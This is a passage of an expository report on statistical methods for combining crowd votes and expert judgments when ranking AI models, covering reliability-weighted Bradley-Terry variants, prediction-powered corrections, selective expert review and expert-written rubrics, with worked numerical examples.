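Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a method called Crowd-BT. Instead of a weight, each annotator has a probability η (eta) of agreeing with the true preference. If *p* is the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance that X beats Y, an annotator chooses X with probability

η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

An η of 1 describes a perfect annotator and 0.5 a spammer who clicks at random. An η near 0 describes someone who is usually wrong, whether from malice or ignorance, and Crowd-BT counts that person's votes in reverse. Crowd-BT also differs from the formula with g on easy comparisons. If X is 10,000 times as strong as Y, a voter with a weight g of 0.5 picks X 99% of the time, but in Crowd-BT an annotator with an η of 0.8 still errs in a fifth of cases. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who click carelessly,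 and the formula with g suits those who can't see fine differences.

The researchers simulated 100 annotators who made 4,000 judgments on 100 objects. The table shows how often each method put two objects in the right order:

| Average η | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone at first | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
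| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most annotators were usually wrong, starting Crowd-BT with every annotator rated as reliable produced a nearly reversed ranking, worse than the plain model's. The ranking recovered when Crowd-BT instead started from each annotator's accuracy on just five pairs with known answers.

The improvement on real data was much smaller. On the CrowdFlower platform, 624 people made 12,728 judgments about which of two texts, whose reading levels were known, was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. The researchers say these annotators were fairly good, which left less to correct. The annotators also made an average of only 20 judgments each, too few to estimate each person's reliability precisely.

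Chen, Bennett and colleagues also used the estimates to decide whom to ask next. They needed about 400 judgments to reach 90% of the best accuracy, compared with 2,150 with random selection. But 90% of the best accuracy here means ordering about 62% of pairs correctly, while guessing would give 50%.

am-ELO uses the formula with g and allows negative weights. Liu and colleagues tested it on 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. They kept only the 42 annotators with at least 50 votes each, which left 4,321 votes. Accounting for reliability cut the average squared error of the predicted votes from 0.1238 to 0.1208, a difference about as large as the margin they report.

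am-ELO did better when the researchers corrupted some annotators' votes, for example by swapping winners and losers. For most kinds of corruption, its ranking changed only 30% as much as the ordinary ranking did, and nearly all the corrupted annotators received negative weights. The researchers never corrupted more than half of the annotators, so the assumption that most annotators are responsible always held.

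The newest of these methods is BBQ, which Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) describe in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*. It first appeared in October 2025. BBQ assumes that a rater makes an informed judgment with probability *q* and otherwise flips a coin:

q × p + (1 − q) × 1/2

BBQ models raters as Crowd-BT does but limits η to between 0.5 and 1, so it can ignore a rater's votes but never reverse them. As a Bayesian method, it starts with a mild assumption about every rater and updates it with the votes, which prevents a few votes from producing extreme estimates. Each round of its calculation is guaranteed not to make the fit worse, a guarantee Crowd-BT lacks.

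One of its tests used people's comparisons of 28 programs that compress images. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples of raters and counted how often each method put the official winner first:

| Raters | Plain Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed checks of their eyesight and screen | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

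BBQ was much better at finding the winner from unscreened votes, but screening the raters helped more than weighting them. The methods barely differed in how they ranked all 28 programs. For the unscreened raters, Kendall's tau against the official ranking was between 0.837 and 0.843.

There are also reasons for caution. The tests used a simplified version of Crowd-BT from Google. For four of the other datasets, the researchers had no independent ranking and used the full set of votes as the reference, which tests whether a result is stable but not whether it is right. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study. The researchers acknowledge that BBQ helps little when all raters are good.

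### Aggregate-then-Calibrate

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, start from the idea that people are better at comparing things than at scoring them, while a predictive model scores consistently but may get the order wrong. Their procedure therefore takes the order from people and the scale from the model. It first estimates a consensus order with the reliability-weighted formula above, then moves the model's scores as little as possible to fit that order.

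Suppose people rank four answers P, Q, R and S from worst to best, and an automatic grader gives the answers 40, 72, 54 and 60 points.

| Answer | Grader's score | After averaging Q and R | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 72 | 63 | 62 |
| R | 54 | 63 | 62 |
| S | 60 | 60 | 62 |

Q scores higher than R, which contradicts the human order, so both get their average, 63. That puts R above S, which also contradicts the human order, so all three get the average of their original scores, (72 + 54 + 60) ÷ 3 = 62. Now no answer scores higher than one that people ranked above it. "As little as possible" refers to the sum of squared changes, which is 10² + 8² + 2² = 168. Assigning the grader's four scores in the human order (40, 54, 60, 72) would also fit, but the sum would be 504. The smaller change leaves Q, R and S tied even though people could tell them apart, which is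 a drawback for a leaderboard.

The main theorem is that the adjusted scores are probably closer to the truth than the original ones. If the true scores are 40, 55, 62 and 75, the squared errors total 578 for the grader's scores and 218 for the adjusted scores. The adjustment helps because the sets of scores that fit the human order form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If the true scores lie in that region, moving a point outside it to the nearest point in the region always brings it closer to the truth.

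The theorem therefore depends on the order being right. It guarantees an improvement with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, where δ₁ is the chance that the votes give the wrong consensus order and δ₂ is the chance that the consensus order differs from the true one. Xie and colleagues assume that votes are independent given the true scores, that voters differ only in precision, and that the predictive model's errors are unrelated to the voters' errors. They also assume that the consensus differs from the truth only by random noise with a mean of zero, so voters can't share a bias. If the grader in the example had been exactly right and the people wrong, the adjustment would have raised the error from 0 to 168.

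Another theorem supports the first step. If voters differ in reliability and the other assumptions hold, then with enough votes, estimating their weights gives more precise scores than weighting them equally.

The experiments had a true answer for every item. One used nearly the same reading-level judgments as Crowd-BT, and the other asked 300 people about the number of dots in 30 images. For the dots, the predictive model was a simple counting program that saw damaged versions of the images. These are the average squared errors for one variant of the method in each experiment:

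| Task | People alone | Predictive model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | 8.66 | 29.00 | 8.12 |
| Dots | 65.16 | 11.75 | 9.59 |

Both times, the combined scores were more accurate than either source alone, but only slightly more accurate than the better one. In the reading test, people's scores from plain Bradley-Terry had an even lower error, 7.76. Weighting did improve the order of the texts, raising Kendall's tau from 0.340 to 0.375, or about two more correct pairs in every hundred. But a tau of 0.375 means roughly three pairs in ten were still in the wrong order, so the theorem's guarantee can't explain the gains on this task.

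In both experiments, Xie and colleagues combined human judgments with a program's scores, so using their method to combine experts with a crowd would be an extension. The experts could supply the order, and the crowd's average ratings could replace the grader's scores. In the example, the crowd might have given Q 72 points for its friendly layout, and the experts' order would lower it to 62. But the experts would have to agree on the order. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies agreed so little that a forced order would often have changed scores for no good reason.

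### How experts lose their weight

In a hypothetical evaluation, eight lay voters and two food scientists each compare AI models A and B on the same 100 questions about canning. A gives the safe answers. The lay voters all like B's polished recipes and prefer B on 80 questions, while each food scientist prefers A on 80.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight lay voters | 160 | 640 | 80% |
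| Two experts | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Together | 320 | 680 | 68% |

If every vote counts equally, B leads by 131 rating points. A reliability method starts from this result and compares each voter's choices with it. The lay voters chose the apparent winner more often than expected, so their weights go up. The experts usually chose the apparent loser, so the best weight for them is negative. If negative weights aren't allowed, the experts get a weight of zero. B's win rate then matches the lay voters' 80%, and its lead grows to 241 points.

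BBQ does the same thing more gradually. Suppose the scores give B a 68% chance of winning and every rater starts with a *q* of 0.5. BBQ estimates a 58% chance that a vote for B was informed and a 39% chance that a vote for A was. Averaging these estimates over each rater's votes raises the lay voters' *q* to 0.54 and lowers the experts' to 0.43. The scores then move further toward B, which makes the experts look even less reliable in the next round.

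Crowd-BT would go further and count the experts' votes for A as evidence for B. am-ELO would give the experts negative weights, and Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding annotators with negative weights. They also suggest rewarding annotators in proportion to their estimated ability, which on a platform with this bias would reward people for agreeing with the crowd.

The example is extreme because the experts disagree with the crowd on most questions. Suppose instead that only 30 of the 100 questions are about canning, and that on the other 70 everyone picks the better answer 80% of the time. The experts then agree with the consensus on 62% of all questions, and the lay voters agree with it on 80%. If the answers are equally far apart on every question, an expert gets about a third of a lay voter's weight. That lower weight applies to every question, including the ones about canning,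 which the experts know most about.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the same formula for AI judges. They caution that the weight measures how sharply a judge distinguishes models relative to the method's learned ranking, not "objective correctness". In their simulations, when judges differed in reliability, more votes reduced the unweighted ranking's stated uncertainty but didn't remove the bias in its scores. This argument for weighting assumes that all the judges are trying to identify the same true ranking.

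In the *CoEval* (2026) experiments, adding six AI judges that answered at random to a panel of four left the weighted result as accurate as before, while a plain average became less accurate. But when five judges with the same systematic error were combined with four good ones, the method gave the five all the weight and reversed the ranking.

Experts can therefore be identified even when they are outnumbered. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives an example with three experts and three people who answer at random, and proposes finding the experts by looking for people who agree with each other. Random voters rarely agree, so even a small group of experts stands out. But in the canning example, the eight lay voters agree with each other as often as the two experts do, and there are more of them, so looking for agreement would not single out the experts.

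### Known answers and higher starting weights

Deciding which group to trust requires information beyond the votes, such as questions whose answers experts have fixed in advance. Suppose food-safety specialists use tested guidelines to settle 20 of the canning comparisons. A typical lay voter gets 4 right, and each of the two food scientists gets 16. Weighting voters by these results reduces the lay voters' weight to zero and gives A a 241-point lead.

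The known answers have to cover the questions on which the groups disagree. If all 20 came from the easy questions, both groups would get about 16 right and receive equal weights. The food scientists shouldn't be graded on answers they set themselves. Twenty questions measure one person's accuracy only to within about 18 percentage points, which is enough to tell 20% from 80% but not 70% from 80%. An organizer with many such answers could also estimate the experts' win rate without weighting anyone.

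If everyone's accuracy is known and their errors are independent, the best weight for each person is the logarithm of their odds of being right, according to *Towards Group Learning* (2022). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log 9, or 2.2, and so counts as much as five or six lay voters who are right 60% of the time and get log 1.5, or 0.41, each.

These weights are too generous to the crowd if its errors aren't independent. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent people a group is worth when averaging out bias:

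effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here *k* is the size of the group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between its members' biases. With a correlation of 0.9, a group of eight lay voters is worth 1.1 independent voters, and so is a group of eighty. But weights based on each person's odds of being right would give the eighty voters ten times the influence of the eight. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels by people and AI models, tries to avoid this overcounting by considering two explanations for agreement, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias, and updating both as new judgments arrive.

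Credentials are another source of outside information. *Tournesol* (2021), a paper on a platform where volunteers rate content, considers giving experts more voting rights on topics such as vaccination, where misconceptions are common. The simplest way to do this in a reliability method is to give experts a higher starting weight.

In the canning example, the result depends on how high the experts' starting weight is. The eight lay voters each prefer B by 60 votes, for a total margin of 480, while the two experts together prefer A by 120. The tipping point is therefore a starting weight of 4. Below it, B wins and the experts' weights fall to zero as before. Above it, A wins and the lay voters' weights fall to zero. A program that tries many starting points and keeps the best fit would choose B again, because fitting the eight lay voters explains more votes than fitting the two experts.

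When the same calculation is applied to the fiction study, with "human" and "AI" as the two competitors and no negative weights, the result depends on the starting weights. In the first round, the AI won 57% of general readers' 2,850 judgments of quality and 27% of trained readers' 450. With equal starting weights, the AI is slightly ahead and the trained readers' weight falls to zero. If the trained readers start with a weight of 2, the human writers are ahead and the general readers' weight falls to zero. This time the solution that favors the trained readers fits the votes better, because their preference is much stronger. The best fit gives more weight to large and consistent groups, whether or not they are right.

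A Bayesian method can build an expert's credential into its assumptions about that rater instead of using it only as a starting point. In BBQ, the assumption about a rater has the same effect as a number of imaginary earlier votes. Aczel and colleagues use the same assumption for everyone, but an organizer could use a more favorable one for verified experts. The assumption matters less as real votes accumulate. If it is worth 20 votes, it makes up only a sixth of the evidence after the expert has cast 100.

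### When there is no single true score

All these methods assume that each AI model has one true score and that voters differ only in how well they perceive it. This assumption makes sense for counting dots. Xie and colleagues say their method is for standardized assessments, not for satisfying individual preferences. When delivery couriers disagree about how hard a route is, the researchers attribute the disagreement to differences in expertise rather than preferences.

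The assumption fails when groups use different criteria. When eye doctors compared AMIE's answers with human ones, residents mostly preferred the AI's answers and consultants mostly preferred the human ones, with the AI slightly ahead overall. A reliability method would therefore give the residents the highest weights and the consultants a weight of zero or less. The consultants may have wanted shorter answers, but the formula cannot distinguish a doctor who judges carefully by another standard from an unreliable one.

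Some evidence suggests that this matters on public platforms too. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 arena voters. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04. It rose to 0.43 with Elo ratings, so much of the apparent disagreement may come from fitting a ranking to one person's few votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Chatbot Arena's votes don't fit the rule of one score per model. Differences between voters could explain this, but so could the way people compare similar answers, and the paper notes that Arena's data can't separate the two.

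One alternative is a mixture model, which assumes several hidden groups of voters, each with its own scores, and estimates both the scores and the groups' sizes. Fang and colleagues describe such models as appealing in practice but "notoriously difficult to analyze". An organizer who already knows who the experts are doesn't need to infer the groups from the votes.

### Who cast each vote

To estimate a voter's reliability, an organizer has to know which votes that person cast. The 2023 release of Arena votes that Liu and colleagues used included a label for each annotator. Moondra and colleagues point out that the later public release of about 140,000 votes does not identify voters, so they had to treat each vote as coming from a separate user. Nobody outside Arena can apply these methods to that release. Arena probably could, since the study of voters' rising standards used identifiers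 derived from network addresses, although people in one office may share an address.

Labels would help only with frequent voters. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had fewer than three votes per user on average, and the am-ELO study's requirement of 50 votes per annotator removed 87% of its votes. The methods are better suited to paid panels, in which each person judges many pairs. The published votes from the video study WorldJen, for instance, include the necessary labels. But a label shows only which votes came from the same person, so the organizer has to record separately whether that person is an expert.

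## Correcting crowd votes with a small set of expert judgments

With reliability weights, a large crowd can end up defining what counts as a good judge. An organizer can prevent this by deciding in advance that the experts' opinion is the target and treating crowd votes as a cheap, possibly biased measurement of it. The crowd then can't outvote the experts, but its votes can still improve the precision of an estimate based on a few expert judgments.

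The goal is to estimate the expert win rate, the share of all prompts on which experts would prefer model A to model B if they judged every one.

### The correction

Suppose crowd voters compare answers from A and B on 10,000 prompts and choose A 60% of the time. The organizer picks 400 of these prompts at random and has experts judge the same answers. On these 400, the crowd chose A 58% of the time and the experts chose A 45%.

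The crowd was 13 points too generous to A on the sample. Because the sample is random, the gap should be about the same on the other prompts, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 13 = 47%. In general:

corrected win rate = crowd average on all items + average of (expert − crowd) on the items that both judged

The crowd's votes alone put A 70 rating points ahead. After the correction A is 21 points behind.

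Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions, such as those of protein structures, but few real measurements. For a simple average, it matches the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

The same sum can be written as 45 + (60 − 58) = 47. The experts' 45% is already an unbiased estimate, but it depends on which 400 prompts they happened to get. In the crowd's votes, A did two points worse on those prompts than on the full set, so the experts would probably have preferred A slightly more often on the full set too. Statisticians call a cheap measurement used this way a control variate.

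How precise the result is depends on how often the two groups chose the same answer. Suppose they agreed on 300 of the 400 prompts:

| | Experts choose A | Experts choose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd chooses A | 156 | 76 | 232 |
| Crowd chooses B | 24 | 144 | 168 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. With *n* items judged by both groups and *N* judged by the crowd, it is

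√(variance of (expert − crowd) ÷ n + variance of crowd votes ÷ N)

The first variance is 0.233 and the second is 0.24, so the standard error is √(0.233/400 + 0.24/10,000), or 2.5 percentage points. (The formula treats the two sets of prompts as separate, which makes little difference here.) The experts' 45% alone has about the same standard error. The correction removed the crowd's bias, but the 10,000 crowd votes barely made the estimate more precise than the expert judgments alone.

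### The best weight on crowd votes

The correction gained so little because it trusted the crowd too much. It adjusted the experts' result by the full two points, although the crowd often disagrees with experts about individual prompts. A weight *w* can shrink the adjustment:

estimate = expert average + w × (crowd average on all items − crowd average on the sample)

A weight of 1 applies the full correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the crowd votes. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, because the difference in parentheses averages to zero over many random samples.

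If the crowd has voted on far more items than the experts, the variance of the estimate is 1/n times

variance of expert verdicts − 2w × covariance + w² × variance of crowd votes

The covariance measures how much the two groups' verdicts move together from prompt to prompt. This expression is smallest when *w* equals the covariance divided by the variance of the crowd votes. The estimate's variance is then 1 − r² times that of the experts' average alone, where *r* is the correlation between expert and crowd verdicts. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) gives a short proof.

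In the example, the covariance is 156/400 − 0.45 × 0.58 = 0.129, and the crowd's variance on the sample is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, so the best weight is 0.53. The estimate becomes 45 + 0.53 × 2 = 46.1%. Its standard error falls to 2.1 points, about the same as with 540 expert judgments and no crowd votes.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) built this adjustment into prediction-powered inference. The method estimates the weight from the data, so it falls back on the experts' average if the crowd's votes are useless. Estimating the weight and the win rate from the same expert judgments introduces a slight bias, which is negligible with 400 judgments but could matter with 20.

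### When the crowd saves little expert time

With abundant crowd votes and the best weight, each expert judgment does the work of 1/(1 − r²) judgments. If both groups split their votes evenly between the two models, *r* is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 75% agreement gives an *r* of 0.5. The table shows how many expert judgments 400 would be worth:

| Expert–crowd agreement | r | With the full correction | With the best weight |
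|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 286 | 440 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 400 | 533 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 667 | 784 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,000 | 2,105 |

At 65% agreement, the full correction is worse than ignoring the crowd's votes. Even with the best weight, agreement must reach about 85% before the crowd doubles the value of expert time. In the 2024 check of Chatbot Arena, crowd voters agreed with graduate students in 73% to 83% of battles, but one model won most of them, so *r* is lower than the table suggests.

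Adding more crowd votes barely helps once there are already many. If the crowd agrees with experts 75% of the time, 10,000 crowd votes make 400 expert judgments as informative as 526 expert judgments alone, and a million would make them as informative as 533.

The size of the crowd's bias doesn't affect how useful its votes are. Votes biased toward A by 30 points are still very useful if they otherwise track the experts' choices closely from prompt to prompt. A crowd whose average happens to match the experts' is useless if its individual choices are unrelated to theirs. Even votes that tend to be the opposite of the experts' are informative, because the best weight is then negative. Crowd-BT can also count votes in reverse, but here the expert sample determines when to do so.

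Redistributing the crowd's votes across prompts can help more than collecting new ones. Suppose five voters judge each of 2,000 prompts, instead of one voter judging each of 10,000, and the organizer averages the five votes. If each voter agrees with the experts 75% of the time and their errors are independent, *r* rises to 0.79, and 400 expert judgments combined with the crowd votes give as precise an estimate as 800 expert judgments alone. If all five voters make the same mistakes, four of the five votes are redundant, and the combined estimate is only as precise as one from 500 expert judgments.

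Disagreement among experts also limits the gain. If two experts agree on only 80% of evenly split pairs, even a crowd that perfectly predicts the experts' average opinion can't make each expert judgment worth more than 2.5 judgments used alone. For raters who agree as little as the psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies, the limit would be about 1.4.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used automatic metrics to reduce the number of human judgments needed to evaluate summaries and answers to questions, but saved only 7% to 13%. The metrics correlated poorly with the judgments, and the judgments were noisy. For overall summary quality, differences between raters were as large as real differences between summaries, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the number of judgments needed. Asking people to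 edit a summary until it was good, and counting the edits, cut this relative noise to about a third.

Later tests with AI judges also found modest savings. Zhou and colleagues estimated win rates between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena from a few human votes and many AI verdicts. Using GPT-4 as the judge saved 12.2% of the human votes on average. Using a small judge fine-tuned on votes about other models saved 24.8%, which corresponds to the 75% row in the table. They also found that *r*² predicts the saving accurately. An organizer can therefore have experts judge a small random batch first to find out whether the crowd's votes are worth using.

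The best share of items to send to experts depends on what each judgment costs and how often the crowd agrees with experts. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this share under the full correction. At 85% agreement, if a crowd vote costs a hundredth as much as an expert judgment, experts should judge about 12% of the items. At 75% agreement, the full correction gains nothing, so under the formula it is best to use only experts.

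An organizer can also add a group of raters between the crowd and the experts. Suppose graduate students judge 2,000 of the prompts and experts judge 400 of those. If the students score A seven points lower than the crowd does, and the experts score it five points lower than the students do, the estimate is 60 − 7 − 5 = 48%. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget among several raters that differ in price and quality. In its experiments, the cheaper raters were AI models. The method relied on the cheapest ones when the budget was small and added better ones as it grew.

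### From one pair to a leaderboard

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, extend the correction to Bradley-Terry ratings. The corrected ratings minimize a combination of three misfits between ratings and votes, where *w* is again the weight on the cheap votes:

misfit to expert votes − w × misfit to cheap votes on the same battles + w × misfit to all cheap votes

A test of this method on about 16,000 Chatbot Arena battles between 20 models used GPT-4o mini for the cheap votes. Its votes made each human vote 20% to 25% more informative, and votes from other AI judges raised that gain to as much as 35%.

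In these Arena tests, however, the method used cheap AI verdicts to estimate the crowd's votes. Boyeau and colleagues suggest that the same method, with the same mathematics, could combine crowd labels with expert ones, but they didn't try it. No voting platform appears to correct its crowd votes with expert labels this way either.

Crowd votes are harder to correct because the crowd's bias differs from model to model. In the fiction study, trained readers chose Claude's prompted passages 17 percentage points less often than general readers did. Subtracting the same 17 points for GPT-4o would predict that trained readers choose its passages 45% of the time, but they chose them only 19% of the time. Experts therefore have to judge some answers from every model on the leaderboard, including each new one.

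The sample must also be random. If experts choose which battles to judge, they may pick ones in their own specialty or ones with an obvious mistake, and the gap they find won't hold for the rest. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the statistical guarantees then no longer apply, and they offer a variant for samples that differ from the full set in known ways. Random sampling is difficult with specialists because a food scientist can't reliably judge answers about tax law. An organizer could instead take a random sample within each field and calculate a separate correction for each.

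### Sending selected items to experts

Having experts check easy prompts seems wasteful, so one can send them mainly the difficult ones. This biases the result unless the calculation accounts for how the prompts were selected.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts are hard and 8,000 are easy. Experts choose A 30 percentage points less often than the crowd on hard prompts, and as often as the crowd on easy ones. The average gap across all prompts is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, so A's expert win rate is the crowd's 60% minus 6 points, or 54%. If experts review 300 hard prompts and 100 easy ones, the average gap in their sample is 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 points. Subtracting that from 60% gives 37.5%, which wrongly makes A the losing model.

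To correct for this, the organizer divides each expert–crowd difference by the probability that the item went to an expert. The organizer sent 15% of the hard prompts and 1.25% of the easy ones, so each reviewed hard prompt stands for 6.7 prompts and each easy one for 80. The weighted average gap is 6 points again. This only works if every item has some chance of review. If no easy prompts go to the experts, the expert judgments on those prompts can't be estimated by weighting.

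Choosing items for expert review by how much the crowd disagrees is especially risky because it misses errors that most voters share. If nearly every voter wrongly favors the three-hour bean recipe, the votes look like a clear consensus, and a system that sends only contested items to experts will never send that one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of expert review should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rating's expected squared error. For crowd votes between two options, the expected squared error is the chance that an expert would disagree with the vote. If experts would overturn 36% of crowd votes on hard prompts and 4% on easy ones, the square roots are 0.6 and 0.2. A hard prompt should therefore be three times as likely to go to an expert, even though experts would overturn its votes nine times as often.

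| Split of 400 expert reviews | Hard | Easy | Equivalent number of random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Best | 171 | 229 | about 520 |
| Mostly hard | 300 | 100 | about 345 |

Even in the best split, most reviews go to easy prompts because there are so many of them. The 300 to 100 split is worse than a random sample even after weighting, because each reviewed easy prompt gets so much weight that a single disagreement changes the result a lot.

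Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The expensive rater was a majority vote of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a much smaller AI model. Selective review reached a typical error of five percentage points for about 40% of the cost of using only the expensive rater. But most of that saving came from combining the two raters, and choosing items at a fixed random rate did nearly as well. Selection helped more when the researchers kept only the prompts on which the small model was most or least certain. Selection also helped little in their test with human judgments of whether answers were correct and supported by a document. The likely reason is that the small models' certainty was a poor guide to their errors.

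#### Disagreement between AI models

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (September 2026), He, Zhou and colleagues used disagreement between AI models to choose cases for experts. They wanted to improve a codebook, the written rules for labeling data, rather than estimate a win rate. Six AI models from different companies sorted 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors into 30 categories of teaching strategy. Each remark got a disagreement score from 0, if all six models chose the same label, to 1, if all six chose different ones. An even split between two labels scored 0.39.

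The researchers then picked 120 remarks on which the models disagreed and had two education experts label 60 each and explain their reasons. Another AI model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. With each version of the codebook, the six models labeled 4,032 other remarks, and the researchers compared their combined labels with ones the experts had agreed on:

| Codebook | Time per expert in the test | Accuracy |
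|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Experts edit an AI's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answer an AI's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts label and explain difficult cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | – | 57.8% |

Three hours of explaining difficult cases apparently helped more than six months of revision, but the same two experts did both. By the time they explained the cases, they could draw on what they had learned from six months with the data. They also did the tasks in the order shown, so they had the most practice by the last one. The study didn't include a comparison group of randomly chosen cases, so it can't show that picking cases by disagreement helped. The improvement may have come from the experts' explanations instead.

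Selection bias is less of a problem here because nobody averages the 120 labels into a score. A mistake shared by all six models would still never reach an expert. Disagreement does point to difficult cases, as accuracy on an earlier set of 825 remarks fell when three of the models disagreed more. No one has tested whether disagreement would also identify the battles in which experts would overrule a crowd.

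### Having experts write the rubric

Experts can also spend their time writing rubrics that other people or AI models apply. For the question about canning green beans, a food scientist might write four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that boiling water is unsafe for green beans | 10 | yes | no |
| Recommends a pressure canner | 8 | yes | no |
| Gives a tested pressure and time | 5 | no | no |
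| Has a clear layout | 2 | no | yes |
| Score | 25 | 72% | 8% |

Someone who has never canned anything can check whether an answer recommends a pressure canner, even if they wouldn't have known to look for it. An hour of a food scientist's time can therefore improve the grading of thousands of answers to the same question.

For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model applies them. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for professional tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and engineering. More than 1,000 experts contributed to its 1,346 tasks, such as comparing the finances of two defense companies. An AI model drafted each rubric. Experts then revised it into yes-or-no checkpoints, usually 15 to 40, and gave each a weight from 1 to 10. At least one other expert reviewed every rubric.

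Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the answers. For each task, it was given the rubric and one example, a GPT-5 answer that experts had graded with reasons. Because these examples took so much expert work, the researchers tested the AI models on only 245 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 64.8% and Doubao 2.0 Pro with 64.5%. These gaps are too small to mean much on 245 tasks. ByteDance, which built the test, also makes Doubao.

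The AI judge agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed. If there were no ties, it agreed with them 76% of the time, which is better than guessing but still means it disagreed 24% of the time. The judge also had the lowest score of the 14 models in the published results.

Rubrics also cover only what their writers thought of. An answer could pass all four canning checkpoints and then suggest tasting the beans to check for spoilage, which is dangerous because botulism toxin may have no taste. Experts may also struggle to put their standards into words, as the study of business proposals suggested. The tutoring study is consistent with this, since experts' explanations of particular cases helped more than their answers to general questions. *Xpertbench* excluded tasks that depend on subjective preference, so its results provide little evidence about fiction or design.

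An organizer can guard against missing or badly weighted rubric checkpoints by combining the rubric with the statistical correction. Non-specialists or an AI model would grade every answer with the rubric, and experts would compare a random sample of answers directly, without the rubric. The expert comparisons would correct any resulting bias. For evenly split pairs, if the rubric grades agreed with the experts 76% of the time, 400 expert comparisons would give about the same precision as 550 without the rubric grades.

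## Fixed weights and separate rankings for each group

Correcting crowd votes makes sense only if the organizer wants to know the experts' opinion specifically. An organizer who thinks both groups' opinions matter can give each group a fixed share of the final score or publish a separate ranking for each.

### The weight at which two models change places

The simplest combination is a weighted average, in which *w* is the experts' share:

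combined score = w × expert score + (1 − w) × crowd score

Suppose the crowd prefers one AI model and the experts prefer another. The two models tie when w × expert gap = (1 − w) × crowd gap. Solving for *w* gives the weight at which they change places:

switching weight = crowd gap ÷ (crowd gap + expert gap)

On Arena, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts, and Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts. If the expert-prompt ranking stands in for expert judgment, Opus overtakes Grok in a weighted average of the two scores once the expert score's weight exceeds 5 ÷ 110, or about 4.5%.

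| Experts' weight | Opus | Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1460 | 1465 | Grok leads by 5 |
| 4.5% | 1464 | 1464 | Tie |
| 10% | 1468.5 | 1462.5 | Opus leads by 6 |
| 50% | 1502.5 | 1452.5 | Opus leads by 50 |

Someone who would give experts 10% of the weight and someone who would give them 90% can therefore agree that Opus comes first. They would disagree about the fiction study, where general readers put the prompted AI about 50 points ahead of the human writers and trained readers put the humans about 170 points ahead. The humans come first there only if trained readers get more than 23% of the weight.

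The switching weight is only as precise as the two gaps. If Grok's true lead on general prompts were 15 points, the weight would be 12.5%. If Opus were actually ahead on general prompts too, it would win at any weight.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Averaging works only if both scores use the same scale. Suppose food scientists give a cautious AI model 4.5 out of 5 and a polished one 2.5, while the crowd gives them ratings of 1100 and 1180. The crowd ratings differ by 80 points and the expert scores by 2, so the expert scores would need about 98% of the weight to put the cautious model first, just because their scale has smaller numbers.

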